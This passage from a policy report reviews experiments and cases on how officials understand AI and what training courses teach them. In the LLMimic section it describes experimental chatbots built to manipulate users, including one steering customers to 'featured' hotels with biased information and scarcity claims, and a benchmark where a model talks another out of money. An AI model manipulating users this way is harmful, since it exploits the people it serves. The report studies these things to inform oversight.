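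Lower confidence in safety testing isn't necessarily better judgement. The experiment had no questions that included both good and bad tests, so it can't show whether these readers had become better at telling them apart.

Earlier experiments that Hou and colleagues cite are consistent with this. Inie and colleagues (2024) found that describing AI products in human terms had no overall effect on trust. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) got a similar result when they labelled AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable". Both teams suggested that the effect might depend on the product, the words and the question asked. Palm and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that how a text frames AI can change support for developing it. On this evidence, what a briefing says about AI matters more than which verbs it uses.

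### Chatbots that talk like people

All of those experiments used texts about AI. They did not test human-like language from chatbots themselves, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that," which users may hear every day. Hou and colleagues deliberately left this out. They note that older research, going back to the first chatbots in the 1960s and 1970s, suggests that a system's design affects how people understand it, but that recent critics of human-like chatbots have mostly not measured the effects.

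Chatbot design could help explain why the wording made so little difference. About 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot. If that experience had made chatbots seem human to them, a few altered verbs in an article could hardly change that impression.

The experiment suggests that removing "thinks" and "understands" from an agency's own reports would do little to change readers' views, at least at first. But the experiment tested edited articles, so its results are not evidence that a regulator's rule forbidding companion chatbots from claiming to have feelings would fail.

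### Playing the part of a language model

Teaching people how the technology works may have more effect than changing a few words. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMimic, a 15-minute online tutorial in which the player takes the part of a language model in training. Players first predict the next token, then imitate example answers to questions, and then choose which of two answers people would prefer. A wrong choice raises their penalty score. The tutorial also includes examples of gender stereotypes and manipulation, and shows how a model can persuade people with emotional appeals and personalised messages.

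Fan and colleagues randomly assigned US adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed data from 274 of them. Participants then rated their own AI literacy on ten items. The tutorial group averaged 55.2 points out of 70 and the video group 51.4, an effect size of almost 0.6. That is a large effect for a 15-minute tutorial, but the scale measures how capable people feel. People who have just finished an enjoyable game about training a model may well feel more capable without being able to do anything new.

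The next stage measured what people chose to do. Each participant talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one helped to book a hotel while pushing certain "featured" hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group than in the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, that would correspond to about 37% of the tutorial group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Participants knew that no real money was involved, but the researchers asked them to behave as if it were.

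Higher AI literacy did not explain the fall in persuasion. People who rated their own AI literacy higher were no harder to persuade, and trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the tutorial as after the video. The examples of manipulation may have put people on their guard, or the tutorial may have taught something the questionnaire did not cover. A comparison group given the same warnings about manipulation without the role-play would help settle this. Anyone evaluating the tutorial with an AI literacy questionnaire would have judged it a success without measuring whatever changed people's behaviour.

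The tutorial made people less easily persuaded to give to the charity as well as to the chatbot with no cause. Fan and colleagues accept that this is a limitation, but they also see signs of discernment. Among people who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). These comparisons include only people who agreed to pay, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

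Fan and colleagues also find it encouraging that the tutorial group rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. This is hard to accept, because people who had learned to spot manipulation should, if anything, have trusted that chatbot less. It was steering customers towards featured hotels and, by the researchers' own analysis, often used biased information and claims of scarcity.

Fan and colleagues cite Gallegos and colleagues (2025), who found that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. Labels may therefore protect voters less than legislators expect. Fan and colleagues' own experiment can be compared with an OpenAI safety benchmark that tests whether a model can talk another AI model out of money. GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time on the benchmark, while the chatbot in the experiment succeeded 32% of the time against people in the video group.

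### Whether experience with AI corrects mistakes

Many officials learn about AI by using it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,691 people in all, whose results suggest that officials should not rely on learning this way. The tasks were simple, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist, and none took more than five minutes without AI.

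People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which was not significantly different from zero. On the easier tasks it added ten seconds, mostly because writing a prompt takes time. AI use was also higher than predicted, at 47% of tasks instead of 33%. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so these are errors in the average and may not describe any one person.

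In the last experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or on their own, then let them choose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. Their experience with AI had also made them more inclined to believe that it saved time, and this made their judgments of it less accurate.

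This experiment shows that greater familiarity with AI can accompany worse calibration. It did not test AI literacy training, because nobody taught the participants anything, and it does not show that AI saves no time on long tasks, where the gain may be large. Together with LLMimic, it suggests that a course should test both what people know and how sure they are. A course that raises only their confidence could make overreliance worse. Teaching them to time their tasks and compare the results with their expectations might reduce it.

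### From paid participants to officials

Most officials resemble the participants in one important way, since few have studied computer science. But unlike the participants, they have advisers, more time for some decisions, and political reasons to prefer certain answers.

Advisers can probably help most with exponential growth. Anyone with a spreadsheet can work out what 18 months of doubling implies, so the bias will probably do little harm to a bill that several analysts have checked. It is more dangerous in a hearing or a meeting, where people reason in their heads. Expertise is only a partial defence there, because as *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes, the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. Advisers also have to recognise when a calculation is needed.

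There is little evidence about officials themselves. *Is my visualization better than yours?* includes government officials among those who misperceived the spread of COVID-19, and Lammers and colleagues point to President Trump's attention to the low early case numbers. But public statements don't reliably show what a politician believes. A leader who wants to keep businesses open has a reason to play down an epidemic even if he understands how fast it will grow.

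Higher stakes won't necessarily make officials more accurate. Banerjee and Majumdar paid a bonus for predictions within 5% of the truth, and the bias was still very large. Political stakes may also cause errors. In the first experiment by Lammers and colleagues, conservatives underestimated the growth of the virus more than liberals did, while a Republican president was playing it down. A legislator whose party has promised an AI boom, or whose voters fear one, may find some forecasts easier to believe than others.

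The finding on wording probably applies to an official who reads a single briefing, but perhaps not to one who reads about AI every week for years. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over time. The persuasion results are harder to apply to officials. Lobbyists spend months trying to persuade them, often with arguments that include some sound ones, and an official who became equally resistant to all of those arguments would not make better decisions.

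Yu and colleagues' results may apply to officials more directly than the trivial tasks suggest, because many officials also use chatbots for short office jobs. In an earlier experiment by Becker and colleagues, professional software developers expected AI assistance to speed them up, but it slowed them by 19%, so skilled workers can also misjudge whether AI saves them time. A department head deciding how many posts AI can replace should first time the work rather than rely on how fast it feels.

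## Five cases in which an official's understanding shaped a decision

Very few of the people in those experiments held public office. The five cases below concern people who did, and the reader can follow a belief from an official's own words to any effects it had. In some cases, it is doubtful that the official misunderstood anything.

### Chris Murphy on ChatGPT and chemistry

In March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject and that the chemistry "wasn't built into the model". According to Murphy, ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" and then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked. He warned that "something is coming" and that "we aren't ready".

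The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell replied, "Every sentence is incorrect." She recalls in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that her reply got more likes than anything she had ever tweeted (Mitchell, 2023).

She was right about "decided". OpenAI chose the training text, ran the training and added a chat interface to the resulting model. Emily Bender told Gizmodo (2023) that ChatGPT answers chemistry questions from the public because OpenAI gave it that interface. Murphy's version leaves out the company, the only party involved that a senator can regulate.

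The claim that chemistry "wasn't built into the model" is partly right. Mitchell objects that the training data contained lots of text about chemistry. But no programmer wrote rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, and developers can be surprised by what a model picks up. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports a later example. The physicist Alex Lupsasca had derived new symmetries of black holes, a calculation he thought only a handful of people could have done. ChatGPT did it in under half an hour. OpenAI had concentrated on programming and had not taught the model to work on complex physics, though training on mathematics problems may have helped.

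"Advanced" was an overstatement in March 2023. On one set of chemistry problems, GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, correctly answered 10% of the questions about salts and none of the titration questions. GPT-4 did better, and it corrected all the errors when given simple prompting and a calculator.

Murphy's last two sentences were a prediction and an opinion about Congress. Neither was false in the way "decided" was, and the prediction has held up well, so Mitchell went too far in criticizing "every sentence."

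Some of the other corrections contained mistakes. A note that Twitter users attached to Murphy's post, quoted in Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything*, called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and its training "not actual learning". The first phrase is on Lin's list of misconceptions. The second conflicts with the name of the field, machine learning, where learning means adjusting weights to reduce errors.

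Vice conceded that language models can do some tasks their developers didn't specifically train them for. It attributed this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the text it receives during use. Models can do this, but ChatGPT learned chemistry during pretraining. Vice also compared a model taking an exam to a student with an open textbook, but a model without a search tool has only its weights to work from.

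Bender told Gizmodo that such systems are designed to mimic human communication and "not to actually understand the language much less reason". Her claim goes well beyond correcting Murphy. Whether a system that predicts text can reason was an open question then, and a senator who accepted her answer would have gone from seeing the system as humanlike to seeing it as only a mimic.

Murphy's best defence is that he was using shorthand. He replied that he knew AI doesn't learn or teach itself the way a human does, and that he was worried about handing so many human functions to it. He also accused his critics of bullying policymakers away from regulation. Mitchell found this strange, because many of the critics, including her, wanted the transparency and accountability he was asking for. Meredith Broussard of New York University was kinder, and told Gizmodo that he was "learning in public".

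The tweet led to a few days of argument and some embarrassing coverage. Neither Mitchell nor the news reports link it to a bill or a vote. Its wording could have done harm in a law, for example one that held the system responsible instead of its developer, but Murphy proposed no such law in the tweet.

### Two withdrawn court rulings

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by CorMedix investors, who accused the drug company of misleading them about its chances of getting a product approved. Three weeks later, the company's lawyer wrote to the court about errors in the ruling. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes them. In three of the cases Neals relied on, the judges had in fact granted the motion to dismiss. Several quotations did not appear in the decisions he cited, and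 two statements attributed to the company or its chief executive appeared to be invented. Neals withdrew the ruling the day after the lawyer's letter.

On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the proceedings, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. He replaced it within three days and at first called the mistakes "clerical".

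Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the committee, asked both judges whether AI was responsible. Neals (2025) replied that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the policies of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information about the case. Both judges said their staff had issued an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. The two letters, dated a day apart, share whole sentences, so they are not quite independent accounts. Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft came to be issued.

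A false belief about AI is hard to find in this case. Neals distrusted the technology enough to ban it for research and drafting, though he had told his staff only verbally. The intern and the clerk may have thought the tools were reliable, or may have known better and been in a hurry, but nobody has published their accounts. The closest thing to a documented misunderstanding is that Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", although lawyers had been getting into trouble for invented citations since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Grassley also told the Senate that a magistrate judge had publicly criticised a lawyer for using AI in a brief, in a case assigned to one of these two judges (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*).

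The judges can say that they acted quickly and that the outcome didn't change, at least in New Jersey. In a corrected 60-page opinion on August 19, Neals (2025) again refused to dismiss the case. Footnote 13 of that opinion mentions that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", so Grassley (2025) is wrong to complain that it made no mention of the withdrawn one. But the footnote doesn't mention false quotations or AI, so a reader would not learn from it what had happened.

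The known harm was modest. Lawyers in another securities case had already cited the New Jersey ruling and had to withdraw the citation. Mississippi appealed Wingate's orders, as News From The States reported, but it would have had reason to do so without the errors. In both cases, the other side's lawyers found the mistakes. Grassley worried that if the same thing had happened to a poor person or someone without a lawyer, the truth might never have come out. This is probably the most important point in the exchange, because the known cases are the ones in which a lawyer caught the errors.

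Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. Neals put his ban in writing, but he exempts ordinary research tools with AI built in, and his own citation checker contains AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain by adopting the technology. Wingate's rule looks more useful than the ban, because a printed case exposes a false quotation whether a person or an AI wrote it, while the intern in New Jersey had ignored an existing ban.

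The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) replied for the court system. A task force had sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff on July 31, eight days after both rulings were withdrawn or replaced. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, recommends that users independently verify everything the tools produce, and reminds judges that they are accountable for the result. It leaves other choices to the courts, such as whether to disclose the use of AI. The office admitted that it doesn't systematically track incidents in which judges take action over AI in court filings.

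Progress since then has been slow. The judge who leads the task force said in September 2026 that it had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, and that more guidance might come within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, "There are no standards right now." In a survey described by Thomsen in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 61.1% of judges had not been offered training or did not know whether they had.

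These two rulings were about securities and schools, so the staff's mistake was in using AI as an office tool. The courts face a decision about overseeing AI in proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. When one side offers a machine-learning system's output as evidence without an expert witness to explain it, the rule would require that output to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The public could comment until February 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the wider effort to write rules for AI, partly because they can't agree on how to define it.

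### David Sacks on rapid take-off

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) identifies him as a technology investor who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto. By "doomers" he meant people who had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full post.

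| Claim in August 2025 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading models perform similarly, and companies keep overtaking one another | Still broadly true |
| No company has pulled away by using AI to improve its AI | True, but AI now seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic considerably |
| Models are specialising instead of one becoming all-knowing | Doubtful: general models have become strong in fields their makers did not target, such as physics |
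| Models are "still at zero" in setting their own objectives | Much less true of AI agents, which can give goals to one another |
| People must prompt models heavily and check their output | Less prompting, over much longer tasks; checking still matters |
| Open models give 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost | Impossible to score, because he named no measure of capability |
| Predictions of mass job loss are overhyped | Impossible to score, because he gave no figure or date |

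The claim about self-improvement matters most. The main evidence against it is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. But that estimate is for 2026, and Lorica notes that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, so Sacks may have described August 2025 fairly accurately. METR also cautions that much of the evidence it saw has several plausible interpretations.

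Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such an acceleration. The company crosses it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had, based on progress it expected rather than progress it had observed.

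Sacks's inference was wrong because a prediction about 2027 can't fail in August 2025. *AI 2027*, published four months before his post, put most of its acceleration in 2027, and Mowshowitz now thinks the acceleration is ahead of that schedule. Sacks could fairly have said that take-off had not begun, or that anyone who had predicted it for 2025 was wrong, but he said that the whole line of thought had failed.

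He also argued that companies could not keep overtaking one another if one of them had achieved rapid take-off. That holds if a model becomes vastly better within days or weeks, but not if progress only doubles in speed. If one company works at twice the old pace for a year while its rivals stay at the old pace, its lead grows by what used to be a year's progress, which is a lot, but the rivals could still catch up. If the rivals speed up too, companies can keep overtaking one another while the whole field accelerates, so competition between them is poor evidence against self-improvement.

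It is better evidence for Sacks's other conclusion, that no single company would control the technology. Still, there are some signs of concentration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's would roughly triple every year. But revenue is only a rough guide to whose models are best, and growth that fast seldom lasts.

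Several points count in Sacks's favor. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the healthy competition was not guaranteed to continue. Many people had seen GPT-5 as a modest advance. The experts and superforecasters surveyed in spring 2026, eight months later and with more data, also expected slower progress than occurred.

It is unclear whether the belief affected policy. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) connects Sacks's view of "doomers" with the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI. But Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and published his own deregulatory plan that July, before Sacks wrote the post. An official can hold a belief because it suits a policy already chosen, and an investor may have further reasons to like it. The post could still have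 made it easier to put off safety rules. By June 2026, Fortune headlines were calling Sacks the "former AI czar", and that month Trump signed the order that calls for a secret benchmark of frontier models. Any influence the argument had didn't stop the administration from changing course within a year.

### Gavin Newsom and the computing threshold

On September 29, 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some modified versions of them. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

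In his veto message, Newsom criticised the threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to the most basic functions of a large model.

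Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This raises the question of why a size threshold would mislead the public in one law but not in the other.

The technical point in the veto message was sound. Computing power is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a rougher one for how much harm it can do. Four months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming. Its base model has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. R1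 wasn't shown to be especially dangerous, but a law based only on size would not have covered one of the most capable models of its time.

The objection about high-risk settings is weaker, at least for catastrophes, because someone who wants help making a weapon doesn't need a chatbot installed by a hospital or bank. It applies much better to other harms, such as bias in a system that screens job applicants.

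The two bills differ mainly in what happens to a company above the threshold. SB 53 requires the largest developers, with annual revenue over $500 million, to publish their safety frameworks. Frontier developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and employees who raise concerns are protected. The bill does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it imposes no general duty of reasonable care. A state agency must review its definitions every year. An imprecise threshold does less damage when companies that cross it must publish documents than when they face a lawsuit over a catastrophe. Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In their June 2025 report, they accepted computing thresholds as useful but recommended that lawmakers combine them with other measures.

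This looks more like a disagreement about policy than a misunderstanding. Newsom knew what the threshold measured and what it missed. The best defence of his two decisions is that he judged the first bill's burden too heavy for such a crude test and the second's acceptable, though that isn't quite the argument he made in his veto message. There he treated leaving out smaller models as a flaw in itself, and SB 53 leaves them out too. A governor under pressure from technology companies might prefer to put a technical objection in writing instead of a political one, but we can't tell from the message whether that happened here.

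The veto left California without a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Nobody has identified an accident in that period that SB 1047 would have prevented. People who understand the technology equally well disagree about whether the veto reduced safety or spared companies a clumsy law.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

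The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when the law is based on a mistaken belief about how computers fail. Horizon, the system at its centre, did not involve AI. It was ordinary accounting software that programmers had written line by line.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to rely on computer records to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament passed the repeal in 1999. Courts then applied an older presumption that a mechanical instrument was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

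The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches at about the same time. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. The presumption let it offer Horizon's figures as evidence without first proving that the system was reliable. A defendant who said the computer was wrong had to produce some evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records of its faults. Many defendants pleaded guilty to avoid prison.

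More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. Some went to prison, including Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a judge sentenced her in 2010. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did create false shortfalls, and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds more.

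The Law Commission mistakenly relied on the view that most computer errors are either easy to notice or caused by someone entering the wrong data. One of Horizon's faults shows why this was too optimistic. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, the screen did not change when someone recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, so they pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times and showed a shortfall of £24,000. The data entered was correct, nothing on the screen revealed an error, and the shortfall looked just like theft in the accounts.

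The commissioners had reasonable arguments. Section 69 applied to almost any computer, and prosecutors often satisfied it with a routine certificate from somebody who knew little about the machine. A strict reading could have excluded good evidence because of an irrelevant fault. Defendants could also rebut the presumption. The commission didn't foresee a prosecutor that would fail to disclose evidence of faults it held.

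That failure probably did more than the presumption to cause the convictions. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. At Misra's trial, the two sides argued about Horizon's reliability and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, so the jury did not simply presume that the system worked. Under the old rule, someone at Fujitsu might have signed a certificate, and the result might have been the same. Still, the presumption put the burden of challenging computer evidence on the people least able to do it, and it gave courts less reason to question that evidence.

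Reform has been slow here too. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases, and the rule was still in force when the call closed that April. The difficulty is changing the rule without bringing back section 69. The ministry suggested leaving routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, out of any change. In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had proposed that whoever relies on a computer system should first disclose records of its known faults and how they are managed. That side would have to prove the system was reliable only if the records were missing or raised doubts.

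Rule 707 in the United States would, from the outset, put the burden on the side offering the evidence, at least for machine learning. A good argument for this is that engineers could eventually trace Horizon's errors to particular faults in its code, whereas a frontier model can give a false answer even when no line of its code is wrong.

### How firmly each case links a misunderstanding to harm

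None of the five cases clearly involves an official who held a false belief about the technology, acted on it without being corrected, and caused harm as a result.

| Case | False belief on record | Whether the decision depended on it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | Yes, though he called it shorthand | He made no known decision because of it | None shown |
| Neals and Wingate | None about AI's reliability; their staff's beliefs are unknown | Unchecked AI output caused the errors | Real but limited; opposing lawyers caught it |
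| Sacks | An overconfident inference from mostly correct facts | Doubtful, since the policy came first | None shown |
| Newsom | None clearly shown | The veto relied partly on a sound technical point | Unknown, and possibly a benefit |
| Post Office | Yes, about how computers fail | In part; undisclosed evidence probably mattered more | Wrongful convictions and imprisonment |

The Post Office case comes closest, although it is the only one that doesn't involve AI. The belief appeared in an official report, Parliament changed the law based on it, and for years nobody with the power to correct it did so. The judges' case has the clearest link between AI and a bad ruling, but the weakest evidence that anyone misunderstood AI. Murphy's case has an obvious error but no visible effect.

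These cases are well known because something went wrong or because somebody powerful said something that others could attack. An official who avoided a bad decision by asking the right question about a safety test would not have made the news, and neither would a judge whose invented citation nobody checked. Missing the first kind of case makes officials look worse than they are, missing the second makes them look better, and the cases alone can't show which effect is larger.

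## What courses for officials teach

Judge Wingate responded to his clerk's mistake by having a second clerk check every draft. Governments, courts and universities more often respond to gaps in officials' knowledge by offering courses. These range from an hour of online modules for a whole civil service to three days on campus for two dozen congressional aides. The published programmes show what the organisers planned to teach, but lecturers may have covered more or less.

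### The courses and their audiences

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a boot camp for congressional staff every August. Its 2022 and 2026 booklets, both titled *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence*, describe every session and speaker. The 2026 booklet lists 24 aides, including some who work for Sara Jacobs, Adam Schiff and Jay Obernolte, each of whom has sponsored a frontier AI bill. Johns Hopkins and Princeton held shorter sessions for congressional staff in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024).

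CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, has a template that national schools for judges can adapt, the *Model Technology Curriculum for Judges* (2026). The template does not set a number of hours, and the national courses it describes vary a lot. France's school for judges offers 13 days of digital training with a study visit abroad, while one Italian course consists of three webinars and a day in class. UNESCO has a free online course for judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff. The European Commission's *UNESCO Massive Open Online Course*, a page on the EU's training platform, outlines the course module by module.

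The Federal Judicial Center, the education agency of the US federal courts, published an introduction to AI for judges in 2023. It explains machine learning and suggests questions judges can ask about AI evidence. The tables below omit it because it is a guide rather than a course. Judges would need something newer to learn about current systems.

Two programmes are for civil servants in general. The British government's "AI for All" has four 15-minute online modules and some activities in each department (UK Civil Service, *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live*, 2025). Apolitical, a company that runs a learning platform for public servants, opened its Government AI Campus in 2023. By July 2025, more than 62,000 people had enrolled in the campus's four free courses, according to Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025).

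| Course | Length | Audience | Teachers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford boot camp | Three days | Congressional staff | Mostly Stanford academics, with some company and former government speakers | Participants get free travel, lodging and meals; donors not named |
| CEPEJ curriculum | Not set | Judges and heads of courts | Judges with technical experience, and computer scientists | Left to each country |
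| UNESCO online course | Six modules, hours not given | Judges and others in the justice system | Experts, on video | Free to take; funder not named |
| "AI for All" | One hour, plus departmental activities | All UK civil servants | Online modules from the Cabinet Office | UK government |
| Government AI Campus | Four online courses, hours not given | Public servants worldwide | Apolitical with academics | Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation |

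### How Stanford's programme changed

The 2022 boot camp included two hours on how AI works. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google and a Stanford fellow, introduced neural networks and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. That afternoon, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang explained foundation models, which developers train once on a huge amount of data and then adapt to many uses. ChatGPT came out less than four months later, so the aides who attended were unusually well prepared for it.

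Neither session is on the 2026 programme. The new sessions cover chips, energy, robotics, scientific discovery, AI agents, governance and how old laws apply to AI. Sessions on disinformation, the arts and the neuroscience of addiction have gone.

The organisers may have assumed that aides no longer needed the basics. Some clearly didn't, including one who had helped draft and negotiate the report of the House's bipartisan AI task force. But others handled health policy, or energy and the environment, and several years of using chatbots would not have taught them what happens when a model is trained.

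The hour-long session on AI agents, held late on the last afternoon, came closest to a lesson on the pace of progress. According to its description, it would examine "how rapidly the technology is evolving".

None of the 2026 session descriptions mentions benchmarks, although several people at the boot camp were experts on them. Deborah Raji, who spoke on governance, works on standards for evaluating models. Andy Zhang, who moderated the session on agents, led the development of a benchmark for hacking skills and has studied how openly developers report overlap between training and test data. They may well have discussed benchmarks, but an aide who has to interpret a safety test back in Washington would have had no scheduled practice in doing so.

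In 2023, boot camp participants acted out a National Security Council meeting about an imagined crisis in the Taiwan Strait, according to Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023). A mock hearing in which a developer presents flattering test scores would be a similar exercise.

### What the syllabuses cover

The next table shows whether the programmes cover six topics. "In part" means that the published description includes something close to the topic. "Can't tell" means that the description gives too little detail to show whether the programme covers it.

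| Topic | Stanford 2022 | Stanford 2026 | CEPEJ | UNESCO | "AI for All" | AI Campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How developers train models | Yes | In part | Yes | Can't tell | In part | In part |
| Limits of benchmarks | No | No | In part | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Trends in capability | In part | In part | In part | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Anthropomorphism | No | No | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
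| Questioning a developer's claims | No | No | In part | In part | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Safe use of AI tools | No | No | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |

Of the topics officials need to understand, the courses teach benchmarks least well. CEPEJ's AI programme comes closest to covering them. It follows a system from data collection through training and validation to use, and introduces error, uncertainty and the reasons a system may become unreliable. A judge who understood these ideas would be well placed to ask whether a test resembled the case at hand. But the curriculum does not mention contamination, or the choice of comparison group that made GPT-4's bar exam result look so good.

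CEPEJ's course is also the only one that clearly deals with anthropomorphism. Its unit on what AI is "and what it is not" teaches that AI lacks intentions, semantic understanding and responsibility. A court needs the point about responsibility in a case like *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The claim about understanding is more doubtful, since philosophers still disagree about it, and a judge who learns it as fact may adopt the deflationary view.

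The descriptions of the civil service courses are too short to show much about what they teach. *One Big Thing* (2025), a page from HMRC, the British tax authority, says the 15-minute first module of "AI for All" explains what AI is, how government already uses it and the principles behind large language models. Fifteen minutes is too short to cover these topics in much depth. Apolitical's course *AI Fundamentals for Public Servants*, which uses material from Stanford Online, covers how AI works, its capabilities, its risks and its regulation, but the outline doesn't give the time spent on each.

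The most useful teaching idea in these documents is probably a workshop that CEPEJ describes. At a seminar in Paris in February 2026, judges gave several AI systems a child maintenance case in which the parents lived in different EU countries. They also worked through the case themselves and then compared the results. This lets judges test AI on a problem whose answer they can assess. The exercise would work equally well for legislative staff, using a bill they know.

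### Using AI or overseeing it

"AI for All" is almost entirely about using AI. Its stated aim is for all civil servants to become "more confident and responsible users of AI", and the announcement gives only encouraging examples of AI in public services. Civil servants who draft rules for AI companies take the same hour of training as those who process benefit claims.

Stanford's boot camp, at the other extreme, has no session on how aides should use AI in their own work. Its 15 numbered sessions in 2026 total 15.5 hours, excluding the laboratory visits and evening talks. Judging by their titles and descriptions, three of those hours are mainly about risk, governance and law, and five are about what AI can do in medicine, robotics, schools, government and science. The other seven and a half cover subjects such as data, chips, energy, business and national security, which matter for AI policy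 but don't teach anyone to judge a model. The session on agents could be counted as oversight, which would raise the three hours to four.

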